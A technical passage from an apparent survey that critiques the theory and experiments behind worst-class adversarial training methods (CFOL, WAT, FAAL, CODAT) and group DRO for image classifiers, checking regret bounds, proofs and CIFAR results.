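Much of the factor 6 is slack. With $C=T/2$, the sharper expression $\big(2C+4\sqrt{KC\ln K}\big)/T$ is about 1.004 instead of 3. The average error at which the bound reaches 1 therefore rises from one sixth to nearly one half, but adversarial training on CIFAR-10 still has an average error close to that.

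More training does not necessarily lower the first term either. Pethick and colleagues remark that in most settings the number of mistakes, $C$, is some fraction of $T$. The first term, $6C/T$, then stays constant however long training lasts.

Taken literally, the mistake bound is even more demanding, because it must hold for every sequence of classes and images. Suppose that at each step the network misclassifies at least one attacked training image. Some sequence then presents such an image in every round, so $C=T$ and the first term is 6. A bound that doesn't grow with $T$ would require a network that eventually classifies every attacked training image correctly, whatever order the images are presented in. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler give an example. If a straight boundary separates two classes with some margin, the Perceptron, a linear classifier that adjusts its boundary only after a mistake,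 makes a limited number of mistakes on any sequence. Pethick and colleagues assume a bound of this kind for their networks but do not derive one.

The proof uses the mistake bound only for the sequence that actually occurs, so one can replace $C$ with the observed number of mistakes once the step size is fixed. A better result follows from keeping the part of the weighted risk that the proof discards. Because $p$ is an equal mixture of the learned weights $q$ and equal weights, the risk under $q$ is exactly

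$$\sum_kq_kR_k=2\sum_kp_kR_k-\bar R .$$

The proof drops $\bar R$, the average class risk. If the error over the run averages 0.55 under CFOL's sampling weights and 0.50 under equal weights, the risk under $q$ is 0.60. With CFOL's actual step size of $2\times10^{-6}$, the regret adds at most about 0.115 per round, nearly all of it from $\ln K/(\eta T)$. The worst class's error, averaged over the run, is therefore at most about 0.72. This guarantee is weak, but it needs no assumption about how the network learns.

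With $C=T/2$, the theorem's step size for the weight updates is about $10^{-4}$, roughly 50 times the value used in the experiments. This step size would reduce the regret term to under 0.005.

The theorem also defines each loss as the maximum over all permitted perturbations, whereas training uses 7-step PGD. The regret argument still holds if $\ell_t$ measures mistakes under PGD, but the bound then applies only to errors under PGD, not under AutoAttack or any other stronger attack.

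### The claimed speed-up

Pethick and colleagues argue that CFOL reaches a low worst-class error after about $C+K$ iterations, whereas ordinary stochastic gradient descent needs about $C\times n$, where $n$ is the number of training images. Both figures omit constants and logarithmic factors.

The comparison comes from Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler's Perceptron example, in which the goal is to classify every training example correctly. Near the end of training, only one of the $n$ examples may still be misclassified. Uniform sampling takes about $n$ draws to find it, and the Perceptron may need up to $C$ corrections, so training can take about $C\times n$ iterations. FOL gives such an example more weight, so it is drawn sooner and training takes only about $C+n$ iterations. CFOL has $K$ class weights instead of $n$ image weights, which reduces the number to about $C+K$. With 50,000 images, ten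 classes and $C=10{,}000$, that is 500 million iterations for uniform sampling, 60,000 for FOL and 10,010 for CFOL.

However, the first two figures are for a perfect result on every image, while CFOL's is only for a low error on every class. It is fairer to compare CFOL with the time uniform sampling takes to reach the same goal. Under the same mistake bound, uniform sampling's average class error over the run is at most $C/T$ in expectation. The worst class's error is at most $K$ times the average, or $KC/T$, so uniform sampling needs about $KC/\varepsilon$ rounds to bring the worst class's average error below $\varepsilon$. CFOL needs between $2C/\varepsilon$ and $6C/\varepsilon$, depending on how much of the slack one removes, plus a term of order $K\Lambda/\varepsilon^2$ that does not depend on $C$. For ten classes and large $C$, the guaranteed speed-up is about 1.7 to 5 times, not thousands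 of times.

The intuition behind the claim is still sound. If one class is much harder than the rest, a program that samples it more often spends less time on classes it has already learned.

### WAT's theorem

Li and Liu treat each epoch as a round and use the validation losses $L_k(f^t)$, where $f^t$ is the network after epoch $t$. They assume that these losses lie between 0 and 1 and that, for every class $k$ and some $\eta\le1/2$,

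$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}L_k(f^t)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{1-\eta}\,\min_tL_k(f^t).$$

Under these conditions,

$$\max_k\min_tL_k(f^t)\ \le\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=0}^{K}w_k^tL_k(f^t)+\frac{\ln(K+1)}{\eta T}.$$

The theorem assumes that each class's average loss across epochs exceeds its minimum by a clear margin, at least 11% when $\eta=0.1$. This is easy to satisfy because losses are high in the first epochs, but it is odd that the theorem would not apply to a network that performs equally well in every epoch.

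The assumption is there to remove a constant factor. The standard regret bound for Hedge gives, for every class,

$$\frac{1-\eta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}L_k(f^t)\ \le\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=0}^{K}w_j^tL_j(f^t)+\frac{\ln(K+1)}{\eta T}.$$

This already bounds each class's average loss over the run. Li and Liu then use their assumption to replace the left side with the class's lowest loss in any epoch. Without this step, the result would not need this odd assumption and would be more informative, because it would bound the average loss instead of the minimum.

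The order of the maximum and minimum in WAT's theorem matters greatly because the minimum over epochs is taken separately for each class, before the maximum over classes. The best epoch can therefore differ between classes. Suppose training alternates between two networks, A and B, with the following losses on two classes.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
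| Network B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Average of the two losses | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lowest loss for each class | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The quantity in WAT's theorem is 0.2, although both networks have a loss of 0.8 on their worst class. The odd assumption allows this case because each class's average loss is 0.5 and the assumption never requires more than 0.4. The regret argument bounds the 0.5 in the third row, but deploying one network requires a bound on the smallest entry in the last column among the saved networks, which is 0.8.

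The printed rule for choosing the final network has the same flaw. It finds each class's lowest loss across all epochs, picks the class for which this lowest loss is highest, and takes the network from the epoch where it occurred. Suppose that three saved networks have losses of (0.4, 0.9), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.2) on two classes. The lowest losses are 0.4 for class 1 and 0.2 for class 2, so the rule selects the first network, even though its loss on class 2 is 0.9. The sensible rule is to choose the network whose largest class loss is smallest, which is the second one here. The loss measured for that network may still be somewhat optimistic, because WAT has already used the same validation images to set the weights.

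For the CIFAR-10 experiments, with 100 epochs and $\eta=0.1$, the last term of the theorem's bound is 0.24. The same settings would give 0.46 on CIFAR-100. These are large additions to a loss that is supposed to lie between 0 and 1. Li and Liu note that a larger $\eta$ tightens the bound, but it also makes the odd assumption harder to satisfy.

The TRADES loss that WAT uses can also exceed 1. A network that gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 has a cross-entropy of 2.3 even without the robustness term. Capping the loss at $B$ would fix this as long as $\eta B\le1/2$, and the factor $1-\eta$ in the regret bound would become $1-\eta B$. With $\eta=0.1$, the cap could be as high as 5.

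### From many networks to one

CFOL's theorem also bounds the largest class error only after averaging over $m$ networks, not for a single network, so A and B together would again count as having error 0.5 on each class. Setting $m=1$ does not help, because with $K=10$ and $\delta=0.05$ the last two terms of the theorem are then about 7.5. They fall below 1 only with 20 or more networks, and below 0.1 with about 1,300.

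*Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) shows how wide the gap can be with an example of $K$ distributions and $K$ classifiers. Each classifier is always wrong on a different distribution and always right on the others. A classifier drawn at random has an expected error of $1/K$ on every distribution, yet each individual classifier has a worst error of 1. With ten classes, that would mean ten networks, each always wrong on a different class, and an average error of 0.10 on every class. The best general guarantee for one randomly drawn classifier is that, with probability at least one half, its worst error is at most $2K$ times the bound on the average error. For ten classes this factor is 20, so the guarantee is useful only if that bound is below 0.05.

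A trainer could instead keep all $m$ networks and classify by majority vote. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler do this with FOL, whose guarantee covers every training example separately. The vote classifies every example correctly if fewer than half of the networks misclassify each one. CFOL gives a weaker result because its guarantee covers only class averages. The vote can be wrong on an image only if at least half of the networks are wrong on it, so its error on a class is at most twice the networks' average error on that class. This bound also holds under attack, because any perturbation that fools the vote must fool at least half of the networks. But if the average error on the worst class is 0.5 or more, the bound is at least 1 and guarantees nothing.

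Larsen and colleagues study whether one can convert a random mixture of classifiers into a fixed classifier without losing accuracy. This is computationally hard in general, even when the distributions are known, because different distributions may label the same input differently. If the labels are consistent across distributions, there is an efficient method based on choosing one of the classifiers at random for each possible input and reusing it whenever that input appears. The random choices average out over many inputs, so the fixed classifier has nearly the same error as the mixture on every distribution.

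Image classes satisfy the consistency condition if no image belongs to two classes, but the method would still be a poor defence against adversarial attacks. Changing one pixel by one level produces a new input, with its own random choice of network. An attacker could try many small changes until one led to a network that misclassified the image. The error under attack could then approach the share of images that at least one network misclassifies, which in the example of A and B might be far above 0.5.

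In practice, CFOL returns one network. Pethick and colleagues report that a single network is enough, and their test results support this for the networks they trained. The theorem does not explain why one is enough, because it does not limit how much the networks from different rounds may differ.

### From training images to new ones

CFOL's convergence theorem covers errors on the training set, and WAT's covers losses on its validation set, so neither covers test images. Li and Liu's generalization bound, given earlier, does cover new images. Its sampling term grows as $\sqrt{K/n}$, so ten times as many classes make the term about 3.2 times as large if the total number of images stays the same.

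The printed proof understates the dependence on $K$. It takes a bound that holds for one class with probability $1-\delta$ and applies it to all $K$ classes. The bound could fail for each class separately, so the proof guarantees only that it holds for all of them with probability at least $1-K\delta$. With $\delta=0.05$, this is one half for ten classes and below zero for 100, which guarantees nothing. The usual correction divides $\delta$ by $K$, which changes $\ln(2/\delta)$ to $\ln(2K/\delta)$. For losses up to $B$, the sampling term then rises from $0.06B$ to $0.07B$ on CIFAR-10 and from $0.18B$ to $0.27B$ on CIFAR-100.

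Li and Liu also prove a bound for linear classifiers that depends much more strongly on $K$, with one term growing as $K^3$ and another as $K^2$ for a fixed number of images. The training error term is $K$ times the average error over all images, counting an image as an error if an attack could bring it within a set margin of the decision boundary. With ten classes, an average error of 10% is enough to make the bound useless. Since this term depends only on the average, minimizing the worst-class risk does not directly lower it.

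Both generalization bounds hold for every classifier in the family, regardless of how it was trained, so the paper's claim that they hold only for methods that optimize the worst class is mistaken. Worst-class training can lower the training risk on the right side of the first bound, but the bound also applies to a network from standard adversarial training.

### What convexity makes possible

The theory is much stronger when every class risk is a convex function of the parameters. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries*, Bai, Yu and colleagues study this case for group DRO, which minimizes the largest risk over a set of known groups. Besides convex group risks, they assume that the parameters lie in a bounded convex set, the gradients are bounded, and the losses lie between 0 and 1.

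Their analysis gives both players a no-regret algorithm. The model player's regret compares its total weighted risk with that of the best fixed parameters. If $\bar\theta$ is the average of the parameters over all rounds, then by Jensen's inequality its risk on each group is at most the average of the risks in the individual rounds. This leads to

$$\max_kR_k(\bar\theta)-\min_\theta\max_kR_k(\theta)\ \le\ \frac{\mathrm{Regret}_{\text{model}}+\mathrm{Regret}_{\text{weights}}}{T}.$$

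If the risks are convex in the model's parameters, a single model can therefore do as well as a mixture of models. If A and B were two settings of such a model, the average of their parameters would have a risk of at most 0.5 on both classes. Averaging the parameters of two deep networks has no such guarantee.

This result also gives a more useful comparison than CFOL's theorem because it measures the final model against the best achievable worst-group risk, whereas CFOL's theorem has to assume that mistakes are rare. If the best possible worst-class error were 0.4, the convex result would still guarantee an error close to 0.4.

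The algorithm of Bai and colleagues can draw any number of samples per round, from one to one for each of the $K$ groups. With $r$ samples per round, the error after $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{K\ln K/(rT)}$. It therefore needs a total of about

$$\frac{K\ln K}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-group risk, whatever the value of $r$. No algorithm can do better than order $K/\varepsilon^2$, so only the logarithm is left to improve. Going from 10 groups to 100 multiplies the requirement by 20, and halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies it by four. Larger $r$ mainly saves time. To reach the same risk on a set of online comments divided into 16 groups, a method that used one sample per round took 8 to 11 times as long.

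All of these experiments trained linear classifiers, and for the comments, the inputs came from a frozen language model. Worst-class adversarial training of a linear classifier can satisfy the same assumptions. Its loss on any one altered image is convex in the parameters, and the maximum of a set of convex functions is convex, so the loss under attack is also convex. If the inputs and parameters are bounded, the bounds on the loss and gradients hold after rescaling.

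### What is known without convexity

For more general models, most results guarantee only convergence to a stationary point, where small changes to the parameters or weights bring almost no improvement. *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (Khan and Xu, 2026) gives one of the most general results of this kind and lists group DRO among its applications.

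The theorems require the objective to be weakly convex in the model parameters, meaning that it becomes convex if one adds a large enough multiple of the squared length of the parameter vector. They also require a form of the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz property in the weights $p$. If the objective at $p$ is below its maximum over the weights by some gap, the size of the gradient with respect to $p$ (after allowing for the constraints on the weights) must be at least a constant times that gap raised to a power $\kappa$. The weighted class risk is linear in $p$, so it meets this condition with $\kappa=1$.

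For a smooth objective with $\kappa=1$, their algorithm needs about $\varepsilon^{-6}$ samples to find a point where both gradients are at most $\varepsilon$ in root-mean-square size. For a fixed training set of $n$ images, it needs about $\sqrt n\,\varepsilon^{-4}$. For objectives with a certain non-smooth structure, the bound is $\varepsilon^{-7}$. Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the number of samples by 64 in the first case, compared with four in the convex theory, where $\varepsilon$ measures excess risk rather than gradient size. Adding a chi-squared penalty on the class weights would give $\kappa=1/2$ and reduce $\varepsilon^{-6}$ to $\varepsilon^{-3}$, so limiting the weights can make the optimization easier as well as the objective less extreme.

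A stationary point may be useless. One example is a network whose parameters are all zero and whose hidden units output zero when their input is zero. It gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 for every image, so every class has the same risk, 2.3. With equal class weights, the gradient for the network's parameters is zero, and no other class weights would give a higher risk. This is an exact stationary point for both players, but robust accuracy is no better than chance. Training from random starting parameters avoids this point, but the theorem does not exclude others like it.

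Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* that reaching a stationary point is not enough even for learning a single neuron without groups. They prove a stronger result for one neuron under the worst mixture of $K$ groups. For inputs with $d$ components, about $Kd/\varepsilon^2$ samples suffice to find parameters whose squared distance from the best ones is at most $c\cdot\mathrm{OPT}+\varepsilon$, where OPT is the best neuron's loss on its worst group and $c$ is a constant greater than 1. The result uses squared loss, allows arbitrary label errors, and requires that extreme inputs be rare and that inputs vary enough in every direction. Even with one group, no polynomial-time algorithm can match the best loss exactly in this setting. A ResNet-18 has thousands of such units in many layers, so this theory is far from covering CFOL or WAT.

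### Which assumptions deep networks meet

The table compares the main assumptions with the usual case, a ResNet with batch normalization trained on PGD attacks.

| Assumption | Where it appears | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Losses lie between 0 and 1 | CFOL, WAT, convex group DRO | Yes for CFOL's record of mistakes; no for cross-entropy or TRADES without a cap |
| Mistakes are rare for any sequence | CFOL | No, at current levels of robust error |
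| The attack finds the exact maximum | CFOL | No, so the result covers only errors under PGD |
| Each class's average loss clearly exceeds its minimum | WAT | Usually, and the validation losses show whether it does |
| Class risks are convex in the parameters | Convex group DRO | No |
| The objective is smooth or weakly convex | Khan and Xu | No with ReLU units |
| The objective is concave in the class weights | Convex group DRO; sufficient for Khan and Xu | Yes, because it is linear |

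ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, violate weak convexity when a later layer multiplies their output by a negative number. The corner at zero then bends downwards, and adding a smooth quadratic cannot make it convex. With smooth activation functions and bounded parameters, the largest loss over all permitted perturbations would be weakly convex, but only if the attack finds that loss exactly.

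The algorithms in the non-convex theory also differ from those used for adversarial training. Khan and Xu's method uses variance reduction. It occasionally computes an accurate gradient and corrects it in between by evaluating the same images on two successive versions of the network. Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs*, point out that such methods usually work poorly in deep learning, because random image changes and batch normalization mean an image has no fixed loss function. Their optimizer, ALSO, combines group weights and a KL penalty with Adam, a widely used method that adapts the step size for each parameter. They prove that it converges on non-convex problems, but they too assume smooth losses.

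The regret part of the theory depends least on the network, and a trainer can check it during a run by computing the regret so far from only the recorded errors and weights of each class. If the regret per round is small but the worst class still has a high average error, the weighted error is also high, and faster weight updates will not solve the problem.

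## Class weights computed within each batch: FAAL and CODAT

CFOL and WAT change their class weights slowly, because each round adds only a little to a running total. FAAL and CODAT instead compute the worst-case weights for each batch from that batch's class losses alone and use them for a single update of the network. Neither FAAL nor CODAT therefore needs a step size for the weights or a separate validation set. The weights are noisy, however, because a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images contains only about 13 from each class.

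### The three phases of FAAL

FAAL handles each batch in three phases:

1. Attack every image, by default with PGD.
2. Score each class by its average loss on the attacked images, and find the class weights $p$ that maximize the weighted score subject to $\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p)\le\tau$, where $u$ is equal weighting.
3. Multiply each image's cross-entropy by $K$ times the weight of its class, average over the batch, and take a gradient step.

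With $\tau=0$ the weights stay equal, so the method reduces to standard adversarial training. A trainer can also use the TRADES attack and loss in phases 1 and 3 and leave phase 2 unchanged.

Phase 2 is a small convex problem with one unknown per class. FAAL's implementation solves it with cvxpy, a general-purpose tool for convex optimization. A simpler one-dimensional search would also work, because the solution has the form $a/(b-R_k)$ derived earlier and $a$ follows from $b$. Even so, the general solver adds little time. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* reports that an epoch on CIFAR-10 took 2.69 minutes with FAAL, 2.63 with TRADES and 2.88 with WAT. The gap between FAAL and TRADES is about four seconds over some 390 batches. This gap may understate the solver's running time if FAAL ran with plain PGD, because TRADES also has to process the clean images.

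The score in phase 2 is a margin loss instead of cross-entropy. If $z_j$ is the probability that the network gives to class $j$, the margin for an attacked image of class $y$ is

$$\max_{j\ne y} z_j - z_y .$$

The margin is negative when the network classifies the image correctly, positive when it does not, and always between −1 and 1. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a single image can distort a class's average. If the network gives the correct class a probability of one in a million, the cross-entropy is 13.8, which adds about 1.1 to the average of 13 images. A single image can change the average margin of 13 images by at most about 0.15.

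In the supplement to *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning*, fine-tuning a small ResNet gave better worst-class results with the margin score than with cross-entropy in phase 2. However, the margin score can give more weight to a class with a lower error rate. Suppose the network misclassifies every image of one class by a margin of 0.05. In another class, it misclassifies half the images by 0.8 and classifies the rest correctly with a margin of −0.4, so the average margin is 0.2. FAAL would give the second class more weight, although its error rate is 50% and the first class's is 100%.

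On CIFAR-100, a batch of 128 images is missing about 28 of the 100 classes. FAAL gives each missing class a margin of −1, as if the network had classified it perfectly. The KL constraint keeps every weight above zero, so the missing classes still receive part of the total weight, even though the batch has no images to apply it to.

### Fine-tuning and training from scratch

FAAL can quickly change a network that is already trained. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* takes a WideResNet-34-10 trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD and fine-tunes it for two epochs with $\tau=0.5$. The table compares this with other ways of fine-tuning the same network. CFA adapts the perturbation size and regularization strength to each class.

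| Fine-tuning | Epochs | Clean average (%) | AutoAttack average (%) | AutoAttack worst class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86.1 | 52.5 | 24.4 |
| FRL, 5-point margin | 80 | 83.3 | 47.0 | 33.1 |
| FRL, 7-point margin | 80 | 85.1 | 49.6 | 31.7 |
| CFA | 2 | 86.3 | 50.6 | 24.7 |
| WAT | 2 | 85.3 | 53.2 | 25.2 |
| FAAL | 2 | 86.2 | 50.8 | 35.7 |
| FAAL with AWP | 2 | 85.5 | 52.5 | 36.9 |

FAAL raised worst-class robust accuracy by 11.3 percentage points and lowered the average by 1.7. With 1,000 test images per class, an accuracy near 35% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the improvement over the original network is far too large to be explained by the choice of test images. FAAL's 2.6-point lead over the better FRL run is less certain. Longer fine-tuning made little difference, with worst-class accuracy between 34.0% and 35.8% after four, six or eight epochs.

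The comparison with WAT is unfair because it uses two epochs of fine-tuning, and WAT was designed for 100 epochs. WAT starts with equal weights and updates them only at the end of each epoch, so it trains with unequal weights only in the second epoch. At the step size of 0.1 used in WAT's own experiments, a class whose loss is higher than another's by 1 would have only about 10% more weight in that epoch. The result shows that WAT is unsuited to brief fine-tuning.

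Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) alters the network's parameters, not the class weights. Before each update, it moves the parameters slightly in a direction that raises the loss and computes the gradient there. Adding AWP to FAAL restored average accuracy to its original level and raised worst-class accuracy by 1.2 points. AWP helped much more when the network had already been trained with TRADES and AWP. Fine-tuning that network with plain FAAL raised worst-class accuracy from 25.8% to 30.6% but lowered the average from 56.2% to 49.9%, while FAAL with AWP reached 37.0% and 53.9%. Two epochs without AWP probably undid part of its benefit from the original training.

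The radius $\tau$ controls the trade-off between worst-class and average robust accuracy. When FAAL fine-tuned a TRADES network with values of $\tau$ from 0 to 1, larger values tended to raise worst-class accuracy and lower the average.

FAAL can also train a network from scratch, although it does not reweight the classes at first. In the 200-epoch experiments on CIFAR-10, phase 2 began after epoch 100 with $\tau=0.25$, and the radius rose to 0.5 after epoch 150. The resulting Preact-ResNet-18 reached 33.7% on its worst class under AutoAttack, compared with 30.7% for WAT and 12.9% for standard adversarial training. The averages were 49.1% for FAAL, 46.2% for WAT and 47.4% for standard adversarial training. FAAL's higher average than standard training is surprising, since its weights favour the hard classes. A likely reason is that FAAL also averaged the network's parameters over successive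 updates from epoch 100, which is not part of standard training or WAT.

The results on CIFAR-100 are too coarse to rank the methods. Worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack was 1% for TRADES, 2% after fine-tuning with FAAL, and 3% for both FAAL and WAT when trained from scratch. These percentages correspond to only one, two and three correctly classified test images in the worst class. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) avoids this problem by reporting accuracy over the worst tenth of the classes.

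FAAL takes its weights from training images, and reweighting by training loss may favour some classes that are hard only in the training set. In *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared class accuracies on the CIFAR-10 training and test sets under AutoAttack. They found that the worst class can differ between the two sets, and that fine-tuning with FRL or FAAL weakened the correlation between training and test accuracies. Some weakening is expected, because small differences decide the order of the classes once their accuracies are close. However, their own method, which penalizes the pattern of confusions between classes instead of reweighting them, kept a higher correlation. In a separate two-epoch comparison, its worst-class accuracy was 36.3%, against 35.4% for FAAL with AWP.

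### FAAL's theorem

*Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* justifies the KL set with a theorem. Let $L_{\text{FAAL}}$ be the largest weighted class loss within the set, $L$ the plain average of the class losses, and $n$ the number of samples. As printed, the theorem reads

$$\Pr\big(L_{\text{FAAL}}>L\big)\ \ge\ 1-e^{-\tau n+O(n)} .$$

Here $O(n)$ can be any term that grows at most in proportion to $n$. If it were $2\tau n$, the right side would be $1-e^{\tau n}$, which is far below zero, so the printed bound is vacuous.

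The exponent looks like a copying error. The theorem rests on a result from large-deviation theory, the study of how quickly the probabilities of rare events shrink as samples accumulate. Bennouna and colleagues give the extra term as $O(1)$, which does not grow with $n$. The proof itself cites Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *From Data to Decisions*, who state an explicit version. Suppose someone draws $n$ labels independently from a fixed class distribution $q$ and observes the proportions $\hat q$. Then

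$$\Pr\big(\mathrm{KL}(\hat q\,\|\,q)>\tau\big)\ \le\ (n+1)^K e^{-\tau n} .$$

With $K$ classes, $n$ labels can produce at most $(n+1)^K$ different sets of proportions, and each set further than $\tau$ from $q$ has probability at most $e^{-\tau n}$. Multiplying these two quantities proves the bound. Its exponent is $-\tau n+K\ln(n+1)$, where the second term grows much more slowly with $n$ than the first. For ten classes and $\tau=0.5$, the bound is about $2\times10^{-7}$ for a single batch of 128. For 100 classes and $\tau=0.05$, it is negligible for the full training set but far above 1 for a batch.

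Correcting the exponent does not fix the theorem, because the large-deviation result only limits the error from estimating one fixed distribution from random samples. FAAL's proof uses equal weights as $\hat q$ and a shifted test distribution as $q$. But CIFAR-10's class proportions have no sampling error, as noted earlier, and a shifted test distribution is by definition not the one that produced the training labels. More training images improve the estimate of the original distribution, but they do not limit how far a new one may be from it.

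The inequality in the theorem can be proved without probability. Equal weights always lie inside the set, so the maximum $L_{\text{FAAL}}$ is at least the plain average $L$. For the same reason, $L_{\text{FAAL}}$ is at least as high as the loss under any other class proportions within the radius, but this is not guaranteed for proportions outside it.

This bound also covers only the class losses measured in training. Memorization can make these lower than the losses on new images, and reweighting the ten class averages cannot correct that. The guarantee of Bennouna and colleagues extends to new images, but their method weights each training image and reserves some weight for the highest loss that any possible input could produce. FAAL does not reserve any weight for that loss.

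The claim that KL is the best choice of distance involves a similar confusion. Van Parys and colleagues prove that a KL set with the observed distribution as the first argument gives the least pessimistic estimate among loss estimates whose failure probability shrinks at a required rate. This optimality concerns sampling error, so it gives no reason to prefer KL to chi-squared for class weights. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* nevertheless takes it as a reason to expect an optimal solution to the gap between classes.

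### Is there a class shift?

FAAL is based on the premise that adversarial perturbations cause an unknown shift in the class distribution, and that the gap between classes comes from overfitting to this shift. This shift does not occur on CIFAR-10, because the training and test sets are equally balanced and an attack changes an image's pixels but not its label. Each class therefore keeps exactly one tenth of the data.

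A shift in class proportions could not explain the gap in test results, because the robust accuracy of a class depends only on that class's own images. Removing half the cats from the test set would change the average accuracy but not the expected accuracy on cats.

Attacks change the images within each class, and they harm some classes more than others. Zhi and colleagues point out that attacked cats, dogs, birds, deer and frogs are often mistaken for one another, probably because these classes look alike. Class weights cannot represent changes within a class, because they change only the proportions of the classes. If "class shift" means only that attacks make some classes harder to classify, the premise is true but restates the problem without explaining it.

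As further support, the supplement reports tests on images with added noise, blur or snow, where FAAL often had better worst-class accuracy than other methods. These test sets also contain equal numbers of every class, so they do not test robustness to a class shift either. FAAL does not need the premise of a class shift, because the usual argument for giving hard classes more weight applies to it as it does to WAT and CFOL.

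### CODAT's single loss

CODAT has no separate step for finding class weights. For each batch, the training program attacks the images with PGD, averages the cross-entropy within each class to estimate $R_1,\dots,R_K$, and computes

$$F(\theta)=\bar R+\sqrt{\tau\,\mathrm{Var}(R)} .$$

It then takes a gradient step on $F$. $F$ is the chi-squared worst case derived earlier with the solution for the weights substituted in, so the weights never appear explicitly. Adding this step to standard adversarial training takes only a few lines of code.

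CODAT averages losses within each class, which removes a source of variation that remains in FAAL. FAAL averages the weighted losses over images, so a class with 18 images in a batch instead of 13 counts for about 40% more than its weight implies. In CODAT, the number of images affects only the precision of the $R_k$ estimate. But CODAT's printed algorithm has no rule for classes missing from a batch, and on CIFAR-100 classes are constantly missing. Recording a missing class's loss as zero would make it look like the easiest class and inflate the variance.

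### Joint and alternating updates

Zhi and colleagues argue that CODAT's single loss gives it an advantage over methods that compute the weights in one step and update the network in another. They say separate steps cannot guarantee that the weights and the network move in consistent directions, which may lead to a worse model. CODAT is supposed to avoid this by optimizing both jointly.

The gradient of $F$ shows that the distinction is only one of notation. Differentiating the variance gives

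$$\nabla\mathrm{Var}(R)=\frac2K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(R_k-\bar R)\,\nabla R_k ,$$

because the terms that contain $\nabla\bar R$ cancel. The chain rule for the square root then gives

$$\nabla F=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac1K\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{\tau}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}}\,(R_k-\bar R)\right)\nabla R_k=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k^*\,\nabla R_k .$$

The coefficients $p_k^*$ are CODAT's worst-case weights. A program could therefore compute $p^*$ from the batch, treat the weights as constants, and take a step on the weighted loss, and the network would receive the same update as before. This holds whenever the class risks are not all equal, even if the formula gives a negative weight.

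In the five-class example at $\tau=0.3$, class 1 has a weight of 0.08 and class 5 a weight of 0.38. Suppose a small update raises the error of class 1 from 0.30 to 0.31 and lowers that of class 5 from 0.80 to 0.79. With fixed weights, the weighted error changes by $0.01\times0.08-0.01\times0.38=-0.003$. Recomputing $F$ from the new errors also gives a fall of 0.003. The weights change slightly after the update, but near a maximum such changes have no first-order effect on $F$.

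Danskin's theorem gives the same result for other sets of weights, as long as the maximizing weights are unique and computed exactly. Bennouna and colleagues rely on it in their algorithm, which finds the worst-case weights with a solver and then updates the network with the weighted sum of the gradients. Although the algorithm alternates between these two steps, it follows the gradient of a single worst-case loss, as CODAT does.

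A single loss would matter for an optimizer that used second derivatives, because the curvature of $F$ includes how the class weights change with the network's parameters. CODAT trains using stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which uses only first derivatives. The closed-form solution solves the inner maximization over the ten class weights, but it does not guarantee an optimal network because the minimization over the network's parameters remains non-convex.

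CODAT differs from the other methods in two ways, neither of which depends on writing the objective as one formula. The first is that CODAT computes fresh weights for every batch, as FAAL does. WAT and CFOL instead use weights that reflect losses from many earlier batches, so their updates generally do not follow the gradient of the current worst case. Fresh weights are not always better, because a record of past losses smooths out noise and prevents abrupt swings between classes.

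The second difference is that CODAT uses cross-entropy both to choose the weights and to train the network. FAAL chooses the weights by margin and CFOL by the number of mistakes, but both train the network on cross-entropy. Danskin's theorem does not apply when the two losses differ, so an update in FAAL is not a gradient step on either the worst-case margin or the worst-case cross-entropy. Yet in FAAL's comparison, the margin worked better than cross-entropy as the score for the weights, which suggests that a bounded measure of difficulty, such as the margin, can matter more than using the same loss for both steps.

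## Group DRO and robustness to other distribution shifts

Group DRO minimizes the largest risk, instead of the average, over any known groups in the data, with or without adversarial attacks. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used it to stop networks from relying on misleading cues, and found that it can fail completely in networks large enough to fit all their training data. Whether worst-class adversarial training has the same weakness depends on how far its training loss falls.

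### Group DRO and its algorithm

A spurious correlation links a label to a feature that has nothing to do with it. Sagawa and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, but most waterbirds appear in front of water, so a network can do well on average by relying on the background. Such a network fails on waterbirds shown on land, which make up only 56 of the 4,795 training images.

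Sagawa and colleagues divide the images into four groups, one for each combination of bird and background. For $m$ groups with risks $R_1,\dots,R_m$, group DRO solves

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ R_g(\theta)=\min_\theta\ \max_{p\in\Delta}\ \sum_{g=1}^{m}p_g\,R_g(\theta).$$

The trainer has to know the group of each training example, but the network never sees it. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Draw a group $g$, with all groups equally likely, and then one example from it.
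2. Compute the network's loss $\ell$ on the example.
3. Multiply the group's weight $p_g$ by $e^{\eta\ell}$ and rescale the weights to sum to one.
4. Update the network with a gradient step on $p_g\,\ell$.

This is Hedge with one sampled group per round. Every group is equally likely to be sampled, so the algorithm does not need to divide by a sampling probability as Exp3 does. It closely resembles the reweighted form of CFOL without the floor. The algorithm adds less than 5% to the running time. An earlier method put the weight on whichever group currently had the highest average loss, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings.

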